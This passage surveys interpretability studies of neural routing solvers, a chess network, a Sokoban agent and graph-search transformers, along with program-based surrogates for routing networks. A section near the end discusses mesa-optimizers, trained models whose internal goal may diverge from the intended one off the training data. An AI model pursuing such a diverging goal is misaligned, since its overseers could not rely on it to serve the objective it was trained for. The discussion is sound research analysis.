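Askari and colleagues compare LEHD with model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

LEHD does recalculate everything after each move, and information about later cities affects its next choice. But the comparison covers only part of what an algorithm-level explanation needs:

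- Stored quantities: LEHD's vectors carry information about which cities come soon. Nobody has found a stored cost for a plan.
- Operations: model predictive control compares the costs of possible plans. The experiments do not show that LEHD builds more than one plan or adds up any distances.
- Predictions: the comparison predicts that steering later cities will favour a′, but not by how much or when LEHD will change its choice.

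A simpler procedure could pass the same tests. LEHD's layers might estimate how soon each city should be visited, with neighbouring cities influencing each other's estimates, and then choose the city that should be visited soonest. Steering the representations of the cities after a′ would raise the estimate for a′, even though LEHD never compared two routes.

Testing LEHD on maps where the procedures disagree would help distinguish them. For example, one branch could be slightly shorter over the next five steps, while a rule based on neighbouring cities would select the other. Until such tests are done, the best-supported description is that LEHD's choice depends on information about the next few cities and on where the tour must end. Askari and colleagues claim only "some resemblance" to model predictive control.

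### Were these the first causal experiments on routing solvers?

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues set two numbers in LEHD's final vectors to zero and found that its tours became much longer. Askari and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe studies before theirs as exclusively correlational and say they believe theirs is the first to use causal interventions to explain how neural solvers make decisions.

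Afifi also changed solvers' internal vectors in July 2026, two months before Askari and colleagues did. He pushed the encoder's vectors along directions associated with concepts such as capacity pressure, then checked whether the concept moved as expected. By one measure, the pushes worked for every solver, but individual directions succeeded only 48% to 59% of the time. He did not report whether the pushes changed any route.

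Askari and colleagues appear to be the first to use patching and steering to test whether a routing solver's information about later cities affects its next move.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Their method follows earlier work on games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers switched this off, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares.

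The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. The study tested whether Leela represents the rook move before it plays the knight move.

The patching tests required altered positions that would disrupt look-ahead but not simpler rules. The researchers made small random changes to each position, such as removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

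In the tenth layer, patching the square where Leela's follow-up move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head often passes this information from the follow-up move's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

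A probe predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. This rules out the possibility that the probe computed the square entirely on its own, without using what the network had learned.

The evidence for look-ahead is more specific here than in LEHD. LEHD's current city attends to later cities, but Askari and colleagues did not remove those attention weights to see whether the choice changed. They also did not report how well their probes work on an untrained LEHD, though both tests would be straightforward.

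Even so, Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the exact algorithm. They followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Their puzzles were also unusually complex, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

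### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would play if the computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong in the final output.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles. The follow-up move could still be read from the activations, and patching its landing square still had a large effect, so the look-ahead still worked. But later layers gave more weight to safe play. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela often chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

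We cannot predict Leela's moves from its look-ahead without also knowing what the later layers do with the result. Similarly, even if the routing solver LEHD contains a good plan for the next five cities, another part of the network might outweigh it.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC, which learned the game by trial and error without a built-in planning procedure.

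Researchers used probes to find planned moves in the agent's activations and to follow how the plans developed. Changing the plans inside the network also changed the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve puzzles better when given extra time to compute. This is useful evidence of planning, because extra time should help a planner but not a fixed set of reflexes.

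Bush and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail than Askari and colleagues do. They watched the agent's plans form and found that the process strongly resembles bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. The agent appears to extend several such paths in parallel. Their analysis of the procedure is qualitative, so it leaves open how the network's weights extend a path or choose between two.

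## Algorithms recovered from weights and circuits

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a Sokoban agent's weights build plans like those Bush and colleagues observed in an agent with the same architecture. Two other studies describe step by step how a transformer finds a path through a graph, although they rely more on activations and attention than on weights.

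### Where the Sokoban agent keeps its plan

Each training level was a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the level. To update a square, the network applies a kernel, a small table of weights, to that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernel everywhere on the grid and runs through all three layers three times before every move.

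Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and concluded that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold the plan. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Other channels represent the agent's own steps or combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that, so the network can plan to push one box down from a square and later push another box right from the same square.

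Of the remaining 37 channels, eight hold the next action, eight mostly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

### A plan on a small grid

As a simplified example of how the kernels build a plan, suppose a box is in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 area and its target is in the bottom right corner, with enough free floor around for the agent to get behind the box. The arrows show which path channels are active once the network has found both obvious routes.

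| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| Row 3 | → | → | target |

1. Kernels that read the screen start the plan at both ends. They raise "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also raise "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, because either push would deliver the box.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces by one square at a time. A forward kernel copies "down" from the box's square to the square below. A backward kernel copies "right" from row 3, column 2 to column 1. The two pieces now meet in the bottom left corner, and the same happens along the other route.
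3. On the box's square, "down" and "right" suppress each other. In the trained network "down" has slightly stronger weights, so it wins a tie. The route along the top then fades.

If there is a wall in the bottom left corner, the network gives it a negative number in the "down" channel. The backward kernel carries this number up column 1 in place of a positive one, which weakens "down" on row 2 and then on the box's square. "Right" is now stronger on that square, so the box goes along the top. The same kernels extend and prune plans, so the network needs no separate mechanism for abandoning a failed path.

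Other kernels let a path turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network tends to continue a path straight and turn only when necessary. Once the box has a route, the channels for the agent's steps copy it, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. Eight other channels select the next step.

### Tests of the Sokoban account

If path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous values to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current screen and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

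They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move, in 10,000 situations:

| Edited part | Agent took the new move |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action (two kinds) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes only | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent only | 53.2% |
| Direction found by a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Direction found by a probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

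The agent's channels do worse because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included situations in which it was. The probes do worse than the matching channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

A more specific test supported the pruning mechanism. In 512 levels, the researchers found moments when part of a plan suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative number, and they made that number positive. This stopped the loss 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-range channels, perhaps because negative numbers in the short-range channels also help the network choose between directions. On one large level, the same edit at a wall made the network plan a route through it.

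The account also helped to repair the network, because it identified which weights to change and in which direction. Few explanations of neural solvers have done this. On levels much larger than those in training, a plan fades before its two ends meet. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved a winding 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.)

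Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the pattern of mutual suppression.

### What the Sokoban account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they only partially reverse-engineered the network, and that the kernels amount to part of a model of how moves change the level. They cannot explain two kinds of behaviour. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but their account does not explain when it switches. A small change that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network selects.

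The labels are approximate too. When the researchers predicted each channel from the level and the moves that followed, the correlation was about 0.66 for the boxes' channels and 0.51 for the agent's. They regard these figures as lower limits because channels also hold plans that the network later rejects. They largely ignore one of the network's two memory states, since fixing it at its average lowers performance by only 21.3%. This simplification is reasonable for finding the main mechanism, but a complete algorithm would have to account for the lost performance.

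The paper does not implement the procedure as a program and compare its moves with the network's. The evidence is strong for each mechanism separately but weaker for the claim that together they produce the agent's play.

### Graph search by merging sets

Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler task in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The input is a list of arrows between numbered points, or vertices, and the arrows never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network must name the next vertex on a path between them. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and the graphs had up to 41 vertices.

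Whether the network learned to search depended on the graphs it was trained on. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which long and short searches were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A network trained on these was almost perfect on every type of graph they tested.

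They propose that it uses path merging. The activations for each vertex store a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, a vertex looks up another vertex at the edge of its own set and adds that vertex's set to its own. Take the chain A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I:

| Rounds of merging | Furthest vertex in A's set | Furthest vertex in E's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | F |
| 1 | C | G |
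| 2 | E | I |
| 3 | I | I |

In the third round, A's set extends to E and E's extends to I, so a single merge takes A from four steps to eight. If every set covers d steps, merging two of them covers 2d, and k rounds cover 2ᵏ steps. From the same starting point, a search that extended A's set by one arrow per layer would need seven layers to reach I. All vertices merge at the same time, so the network does not need to select the relevant path in advance. Once the sets are large enough, the right move is to any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. The network could also store the sets in reverse, listing for each vertex the vertices that can reach it.

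### How Saparov and colleagues found the merges

Their method reconstructs a diagram of the computation for one input at a time:

1. Change each attention weight and keep those that noticeably affect the answer or a later attention step that matters.
2. For each weight kept, alter one vertex number or position in the input and check whether the attention changes. This shows what information the step relies on.
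3. Work forwards from the first layer, recording which information could have reached each vertex, and discard steps that do not lead to the answer.

An example counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges from the first layer to the final answer carried every vertex on the path. In 2,000 examples, the method found path merging in almost all cases for the trained networks but not for a network with random weights.

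This is good evidence that the merges occur and contribute to the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes, because the analysis discarded attention steps that did not fit path merging or a related copying operation. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

The network also merges less efficiently than the chain suggests, often combining sets that are not the largest available. It could do this because it had more layers than its training graphs required. Saparov and colleagues use this inefficiency to explain why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14 steps but failed on longer ones, even though perfect doubling over six layers would have covered longer searches.

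### Why does training fail on larger graphs?

In a second set of experiments, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. The share that had learned the training task after 236 million examples fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero for the largest. Larger networks did not solve the problem. They improved faster at first on graphs of 31 vertices, but network size made no clear difference to how long they took to master the task.

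The researchers also trained other networks to write out intermediate steps by predicting the next step of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up. Three layers were enough to learn this, but the networks still struggled as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

Eight layers of doubling would cover far more than 31 vertices, so too little depth cannot be the whole explanation. A network may be able to represent an algorithm that training rarely finds. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger networks, training on gradually harder problems, or a different architecture would help.

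Later work suggests that the training objective also matters. In a star graph, several separate paths lead out from a central vertex, and the network must output the one that leads to the goal. The easy solution is to trace the path back from the goal and reverse it. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), a transformer trained to predict one symbol at a time fails at this task even with plenty of data, but succeeds with a simple change that makes it predict several symbols. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that ordinary next-symbol training reaches about 20% accuracy with five paths, which is no better than guessing. Several diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's symbols in different orders, came close to 100%, though their training was unstable.

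### Shortest paths from a spectral embedding

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output a shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They trained on about a million examples and tested only on new graphs. The best networks were right 99.42% of the time, but one-layer networks could not learn the task.

The proposed algorithm works with edges instead of nodes. It starts from the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a point, and two points are joined if their edges share a node. Suppose six towns A to F lie on a ring road. The edges are AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FA. AB shares town B with BC and town A with FA, and the other edges follow the same pattern, so the line graph is also a ring of six points.

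The next step gives every edge a position so that edges close together in the graph tend to be close in space. These positions come from the normalized Laplacian, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) wherever points i and j are joined, where dᵢ is the number of points joined to i. On the ring, each point has two neighbours, so this entry is −1/2, and multiplying by the matrix subtracts the average of the neighbours' values from each point's value.

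An eigenvector is a list of values that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. One eigenvector for the ring is 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½. The first entry becomes 1 − ½ = ½ and the second becomes ½ − ¼ = ¼. The other entries also halve, so the eigenvalue is ½. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change gradually from one point to the next. A second eigenvector has the same eigenvalue, and using the two as coordinates places the six edges at the corners of a regular hexagon.

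To choose a step, Spectral Line Navigation (SLN), as Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm, compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target. For a journey from A to C, with the sides of the hexagon set to 1, the distances are:

| | BC | CD |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1.73 |
| FA | 1.73 | 2 |

The smallest distance is between AB and BC, so SLN goes along AB to B. BC is one of the target's edges, so its distance is 0, and SLN takes it to the target. SLN never lists the two possible routes or adds up their lengths. On less regular graphs, distance in this space is only a rough guide to the number of steps, so SLN can make mistakes.

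### How closely does SLN match the network?

Two findings suggested that the network had learned SLN. After the first layer, the distances between its vectors for edges resembled the distances in the spectral embedding, with a correlation of 0.92 for the network with four attention heads. In the second layer, one head attended mainly to the edges at the current node and another mainly to those at the target.

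Cohen and colleagues then wrote SLN as an ordinary program, which found a shortest path 99.32% of the time on the test set, compared with 99.42% for the network. These scores don't measure how often the two agree. A textbook shortest-path algorithm would score 100%, within 0.58 percentage points of the network, while working quite differently. The same problem arose with the 2-SAT transformer. Checking whether SLN and the network fail on the same graphs would be a better test.

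The 99.32% may also overstate how well SLN performs. A single eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers used more for graphs that needed them. The network gets no such adjustment for each graph, and its vectors fitted the embedding best with four eigenvectors.

The correlation has a similar weakness. Edges that are few steps apart are usually close in the spectral embedding too, so a network that stored step counts might also show a high correlation. Cohen and colleagues did not report a comparison with step counts.

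The researchers made one prediction in advance, that networks with vectors shorter than 45 would fail on graphs of ten nodes. Such a graph has up to 45 edges, and each edge needs a vector with one number per edge to represent the line graph's Laplacian in full. Vectors of length 64 worked, but vectors of length 32 worked only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. This result supports SLN, but it would support any algorithm that needs a separate number for every edge.

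The account does not explain how one layer computes an approximate eigenvector or which weights find the smallest distance. Attention was less concentrated on short paths, so the network may look up the answer when an edge connects the two nodes. The researchers did not change any activations to test whether the route would change as SLN predicts. SLN is a working algorithm and a detailed hypothesis about the network, but the evidence that the network follows it is weaker than the evidence for path merging.

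### Related tasks, different procedures

Path merging and SLN both choose the next step toward a goal. Path merging stores sets of reachable vertices and expands them layer by layer, while SLN stores positions and picks the closest pair. Someone who knew only the task could have guessed either algorithm, or a textbook method such as Dijkstra's, for which Cohen and colleagues found no evidence.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their networks learned different algorithms. SLN's network had only two layers, which leaves little room for repeated merging, and it had to find a shortest path. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier networks that, much like Saparov's, found any path through graphs without cycles. Those networks also chose steps by distance, though between nodes, so the shortest-path requirement is probably not the reason.

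Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* because they changed only the training data. Their networks had to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. The researchers prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, because each layer can triple the reach. Suppose the network has recorded which nodes lie within d steps of each node. The next layer can detect that the records of two nodes up to 2d apart overlap, and copying one node's record to the other extends the reach to 3d. If no weight is negative, no network of this kind can do better.

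The network can also guess that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. This shortcut works well on typical random graphs. When a training graph has longer distances than the network can handle, only the shortcut reduces the error, so training on such graphs pushes the network towards it.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on all kinds of random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs. It got nearly everything wrong on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, although no distance in them exceeds nine steps. When Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs with longer distances, the same type of network learned a different procedure for the same task and handled the chains.

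Sometimes a network may not need to search. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained networks on facts about a single graph, such as "there is a path from u to v", without listing its edges in the input. On a grid where all arrows point right or up, a path exists exactly when v is neither to the left of u nor below it. A network that learned each node's position could answer by comparing coordinates. The networks did well on these grids, and larger networks did better. They did poorly on graphs made of many separate chains, where no simple comparison of this kind works, and making the networks larger helped much less. Roy and Saparov infer the role of positions from this pattern of successes and failures.

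How different these procedures are also depends on the level of description. Path merging and the tripling procedure can both be described as combining what neighbouring nodes can reach. SLN cannot, because it never determines what any node can reach.

### Can this kind of analysis scale?

All three networks are small, and other circumstances also made each one easier to analyse. The Sokoban network applies the same kernel to every square, so one small table of weights explains what happens across the grid. Its channels also happen to correspond to the four directions. A routing solver such as LEHD has neither advantage, since the cities can lie anywhere and its attention weights change with every map.

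The amount of manual work is another obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 96 channels by eye. For the four additional networks they used an automatic method, which agreed only moderately with their manual labels on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7% for the channels that track boxes or the agent). The method also searched only for types of channel they had already found, so it would miss a new kind of algorithm.

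The method of Saparov and colleagues needs less prior knowledge, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the input length. A network with six layers and 128 input symbols has 98,304 attention weights per example, and the method may test each one against many altered inputs. Saparov and colleagues suggest using small networks to find a mechanism and then testing for that mechanism alone in large ones.

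Researchers who study large language models usually accept a narrower explanation, such as how a model handles one prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast such accounts with an analysis of weights, which applies to every input. They believe theirs is the most detailed description so far of a network of this complexity. Still, explaining most of what one small agent does in one game took a specialized study. Deciding whether nodes are connected and finding a shortest path both have fast known algorithms, and nobody knows whether a network that produces good delivery routes contains a procedure as tidy as these.

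### Do trained networks search internally?

AI safety researchers also ask whether training can produce a network that runs its own search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such a model might arise because planning can work better than memorizing a response to each situation when a network has to respond well to many. The worry is that the model's goal may diverge from the intended one outside the training data, since training only requires the two to agree on that data. Similarly, a taste for sweet food once helped people find scarce nutrients and now makes many of them overweight.

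Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban agent settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The agent has most of the components of a search procedure. It represents future moves, extends them according to the rules of the game, drops those that fail and selects among the rest.

The researchers also argue that the network's goal differs from the one in training. The training reward penalizes every step, so a shorter path earns more reward. They gave the network two unfinished plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network thus seems to prefer whichever path connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

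Calling this preference a goal is debatable because the path channels do not contain a total cost for each plan, and the preference for short paths comes from the speed at which the kernels extend them. The agent qualifies as a mesa-optimizer if it is enough to generate possible plans internally and let the stronger one win, but it is a doubtful case if a mesa-optimizer must score complete plans against an explicit objective. The two-path experiment also used a state that the researchers set by hand, which might never arise in a real game.

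The transformers fit this idea less closely. Path merging is a kind of search, since it explores the graph from every vertex at once, but it only determines what is reachable and does not rank paths. SLN does not explore paths at all. If Cohen and colleagues are right about their network, it finds a shortest path more than 99% of the time without internal search, so good results alone are poor evidence that a solver searches.

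Even when researchers find a search process inside a network, the network may not follow its result. In the chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, later layers overrode some correct moves, including immediate checkmates.

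## Evidence from replacing the network with readable programs

Fitting a readable surrogate that imitates a network's decisions takes less effort than analysing the network's weights. The best surrogate is an ordinary program, because an engineer can read it line by line, run it on any map and change the line that causes a mistake, which isn't possible with a heatmap.

In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such surrogates for the routing networks POMO and LEHD. Their method, EPB, uses a language model to write the programs.

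### A bank of programs and a router

An EPB surrogate consists of a bank of short Python programs, usually 10 to 20, and a second neural network called the router. At each step, every program scores the unvisited cities, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrogate's probability for city a is

π(a) = Σₘ wₘ · Vₘ(a),

where Vₘ(a) is the probability that program m gives to city a, and wₘ is the weight that the router gives to program m at this step.

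In the four-city example, the van is at C and must choose between B and D. Suppose a program that favours nearby cities gives B a probability of 0.9, and a program that favours cities far from the start gives it 0.3. If the surrogate weights these programs 0.8 and 0.2, it gives B a probability of 0.78.

The router computes a vector for every city, much as POMO's encoder does. It then represents each program by the average of these vectors, weighted by the probabilities the program assigns to the cities. This gives the router information about which city each program currently recommends.

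Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the surrogate's probabilities and the original network's, a measure that is zero only when the two are identical. It changes the surrogate in four ways:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the router after every batch of examples.
2. At longer intervals, a language model examines steps where a program and the original network chose different cities. It writes a diagnosis and revises the program. The new version stays only if it lowers the loss on held-out examples.
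3. When progress stalls, the language model sorts the steps that every program gets wrong into types of failure and writes a new program for each type. Programs that help enough join the bank.
4. Also when progress stalls, the training procedure drops programs whose removal barely raises the loss.

A run takes 10 to 72 hours on one graphics processor and makes several thousand calls to the language model. The finished surrogate does not use the language model.

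### What the programs calculate

One program in POMO's bank for 100-city maps scores a city as

score = −d + (1.5 + 2t) · n.

Here d is the city's distance from the current city, n is its distance from its own nearest unvisited neighbour, and t is the progress of the tour, from 0 to 1. Suppose city P has d = 0.10 and n = 0.02, and city Q has d = 0.18 and n = 0.06. At the start of the tour, P scores −0.07 and Q scores −0.09, so the program ranks P higher. Halfway through, P scores −0.05 and Q scores −0.03, so it ranks Q higher. The rationale is that the van may have to make a long detour to reach an isolated city if it leaves that city until later.

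A program in LEHD's bank looks two steps ahead. For each candidate city, it adds the distance to that city, the distance from there to a following city, and a fraction of the distance from the following city back to the start. It uses the following city that gives the lowest total. The fraction is 0.2 when 64 cities remain and 0.8 when four remain. Programs for delivery problems also account for demand, remaining capacity and when to return to the depot.

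Duan and colleagues looked at steps where the surrogates skip the nearest city. In the POMO surrogate, the programs with the most weight usually depend on the stage of the tour. In the LEHD surrogate, they depend more on local distances and on the distance needed to close the tour. The researchers point out that the POMO programs receive the tour's progress as an input while the LEHD programs receive only the remaining cities, which may account for part of the difference. The difference therefore doesn't establish that POMO itself works in stages and LEHD does not.

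The language model also influences which rules appear. When Duan and colleagues removed the names POMO and LEHD from its instructions in two experiments, the surrogates did about as well, so the method does not depend on the language model recalling those networks. The language model can still draw on general knowledge of routing, so a textbook rule may be in the bank because its training data included that rule.

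### How close is the imitation?

The surrogate's top choice matched the original network's at about 94% to 95% of steps on the TSP and 85% to 87% on the CVRP. The TSP figure is less impressive than it looks because Duan and colleagues also found that moving to the nearest city matches about 83% of the decisions in the good tours they analysed.

The other 17% of decisions matter a great deal, because nearest-neighbour tours are about 23% longer than POMO's, going by the optimality gaps reported earlier for 100 cities. If the 83% figure also holds for the steps used to measure agreement, the surrogate matches POMO on at least about two-thirds of the steps where nearest neighbour differs from it. This is clearly better than nearest neighbour, but it leaves up to a third of those steps unexplained.

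The next table shows how much longer the surrogates' routes are than the original network's. Each map has 100 cities or customers and is solved once, greedily. The additive model sums a separate learned curve for each feature. Each coding agent wrote one program.

| Surrogate | POMO, TSP | LEHD, TSP | POMO, CVRP | LEHD, CVRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 20% | 20% | 29% | 22% |
| Mixture of decision trees | 21% | 22% | 16% | 15% |
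| Additive model | 14% | 14% | 19% | 18% |
| Coding agent, GPT-6 | 11% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| EPB | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

EPB is the best of these surrogates by a wide margin. Its gaps shrink further when both the network and the surrogate can search, for instance by building many tours and keeping the shortest. The gap for POMO on 100-city TSP maps then falls below 0.1%. But search can hide differences between individual decisions. For example, it cuts the decision tree's gap from 20% to 8%, even though the tree imitates the network no better than before.

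Tour length measures imitation only indirectly. A surrogate that disagrees with POMO at 5% or 6% of steps will almost never reproduce a whole 100-city tour, but its tours are only 4% longer because many of the disagreements add little length.

### How much of the work does the router do?

Duan and colleagues also tried to make the programs shorter. In the strictest version, each program could use at most two ready-made features (such as the distance to the current city), 15 statements and one branch. One of these programs multiplies distance by −6 and adds 1.5 times a measure of how well the move continues in the current direction.

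| Bank for 100-city TSP maps | Programs | Statements in total | Gap after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, unrestricted | 16 | 537 | 0.034% |
| POMO, strictest limits | 8 | 51 | 0.579% |
| LEHD, unrestricted | 10 | 419 | 0.172% |
| LEHD, strictest limits | 10 | 49 | 0.333% |

Reading 51 statements is much easier than reading 537, but these counts exclude the router, which has about 845,000 parameters in the configuration for POMO on 100-city maps. The shorter programs may have worked because the longer ones contained unnecessary detail, or because the router performed some of the computation that the longer programs had done.

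An experiment that removed programs suggests that the router plays a large role. When Duan and colleagues removed the program with the highest weight, the TSP surrogate's next city changed 94.3% of the time for POMO and 98.1% for LEHD. Removing a random other program changed it in less than 1% of cases. This confirms that the program with the highest weight drives the surrogate's choice, and it means that the remaining programs would usually have led to a different city. Explaining why the surrogate chose a city therefore requires explaining why the router gave one program the highest weight, and the router is itself an unexplained network.

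If the bank contained only the rules "go to the nearest city", "go to the second nearest city" and so on, a good enough router could imitate any solver by picking the right rule at each step, but the rules would reveal nothing about how the solver chooses. Causal abstraction has the same problem when translations are too flexible. EPB's programs contain much more than these rules, but high agreement alone does not show how much they contribute. A useful control would be to train the same router with this trivial bank and measure how much better EPB's programs do.

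The router cannot be very simple either. With one fixed bank for POMO, a one-layer router gave tours 16.33% longer than POMO's, compared with 10.03% for two layers and 9.56% for six. These gaps are larger than in the main results, so they can be compared only with one another. Duan and colleagues list the router as a limitation and suggest replacing it with a simpler or fully written-out rule, though this might reduce performance.

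The two POMO banks contain different programs, but both produce tours within 0.6% of POMO's after search. At most one could be a literal description of POMO's procedure, and the gaps do not show which, if either, is closer to it.

### Does the original network respond to the same features?

Duan and colleagues went beyond measuring agreement by changing maps and comparing the responses of the surrogate and the network. For example, three programs in LEHD's bank favour isolated cities. The researchers took steps where LEHD and the surrogate chose the same city, mainly because of these programs in the surrogate's case, and moved that city in two ways:

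- In the treatment, they rotated it around the current city towards its nearest unvisited neighbour, which made it less isolated.
- In the control, they rotated it by the same angle in the other direction, which made it more isolated.

Its distance from the current city was the same in both cases. The researchers then compared the odds of choosing this city over the city nearest to the current one. On average, the odds were higher in the control than in the treatment, by a factor of about 1.7 for the surrogate and about 4.4 for LEHD. The effect went in the predicted direction in 71% of cases for the surrogate and 76% for LEHD.

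This result shows that LEHD's choices respond to something that changes with isolation, but not that LEHD calculates isolation, because almost any good solver should respond this way. Leaving a city for later usually adds less distance if it is close to other unvisited cities, so moving the city may change the best route.

POMO also shifted in the predicted direction, on average, in tests of two other features of its surrogates: a preference for cities near the edge of the map and a preference for serving customers on the way back to the depot. A fourth test revealed a difference. One of POMO's programs for delivery problems favours customers surrounded by a lot of unserved demand, so Duan and colleagues moved demand away from the area around the chosen customer without changing any locations or the total demand.

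| Response to the change in local demand | Surrogate | POMO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference moved in the predicted direction | 97% | 56% |
| Top choice changed | 43% | 10% |

In these cases, the surrogate relies on local demand much more heavily than POMO does. Comparing their choices could not have revealed this, because the researchers selected steps where both made the same choice. Such tests are therefore a good way to find false explanations. However, even a perfect match would show only that the outputs agree, so it would not identify POMO's internal procedure.

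### Repairing the surrogate by editing programs

The clearest benefit of readable programs is that people can repair them. Duan and colleagues tested this on maps where the cities lie in a thin diagonal band. A good tour goes out along one side of the band and returns along the other. The POMO surrogate instead visited cities on both sides on the way out, then had to visit the ones it had skipped and make a long trip back to the start.

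The 14 programs showed why, since all of them favoured cities close to the current one and none left any for the return. Without retraining the router, the researchers added three programs that keep to one side of the band and changed the original 14 to penalise crossing. A check on the map's shape switches the new rule off on ordinary maps.

| Held-out maps | Gap before, greedy | Gap after, greedy | Gap before, search | Gap after, search |
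|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 24.16% | 7.01% | 8.70% | 1.78% |
| CVRP, 50 customers | 10.88% | 5.94% | 4.17% | 2.43% |

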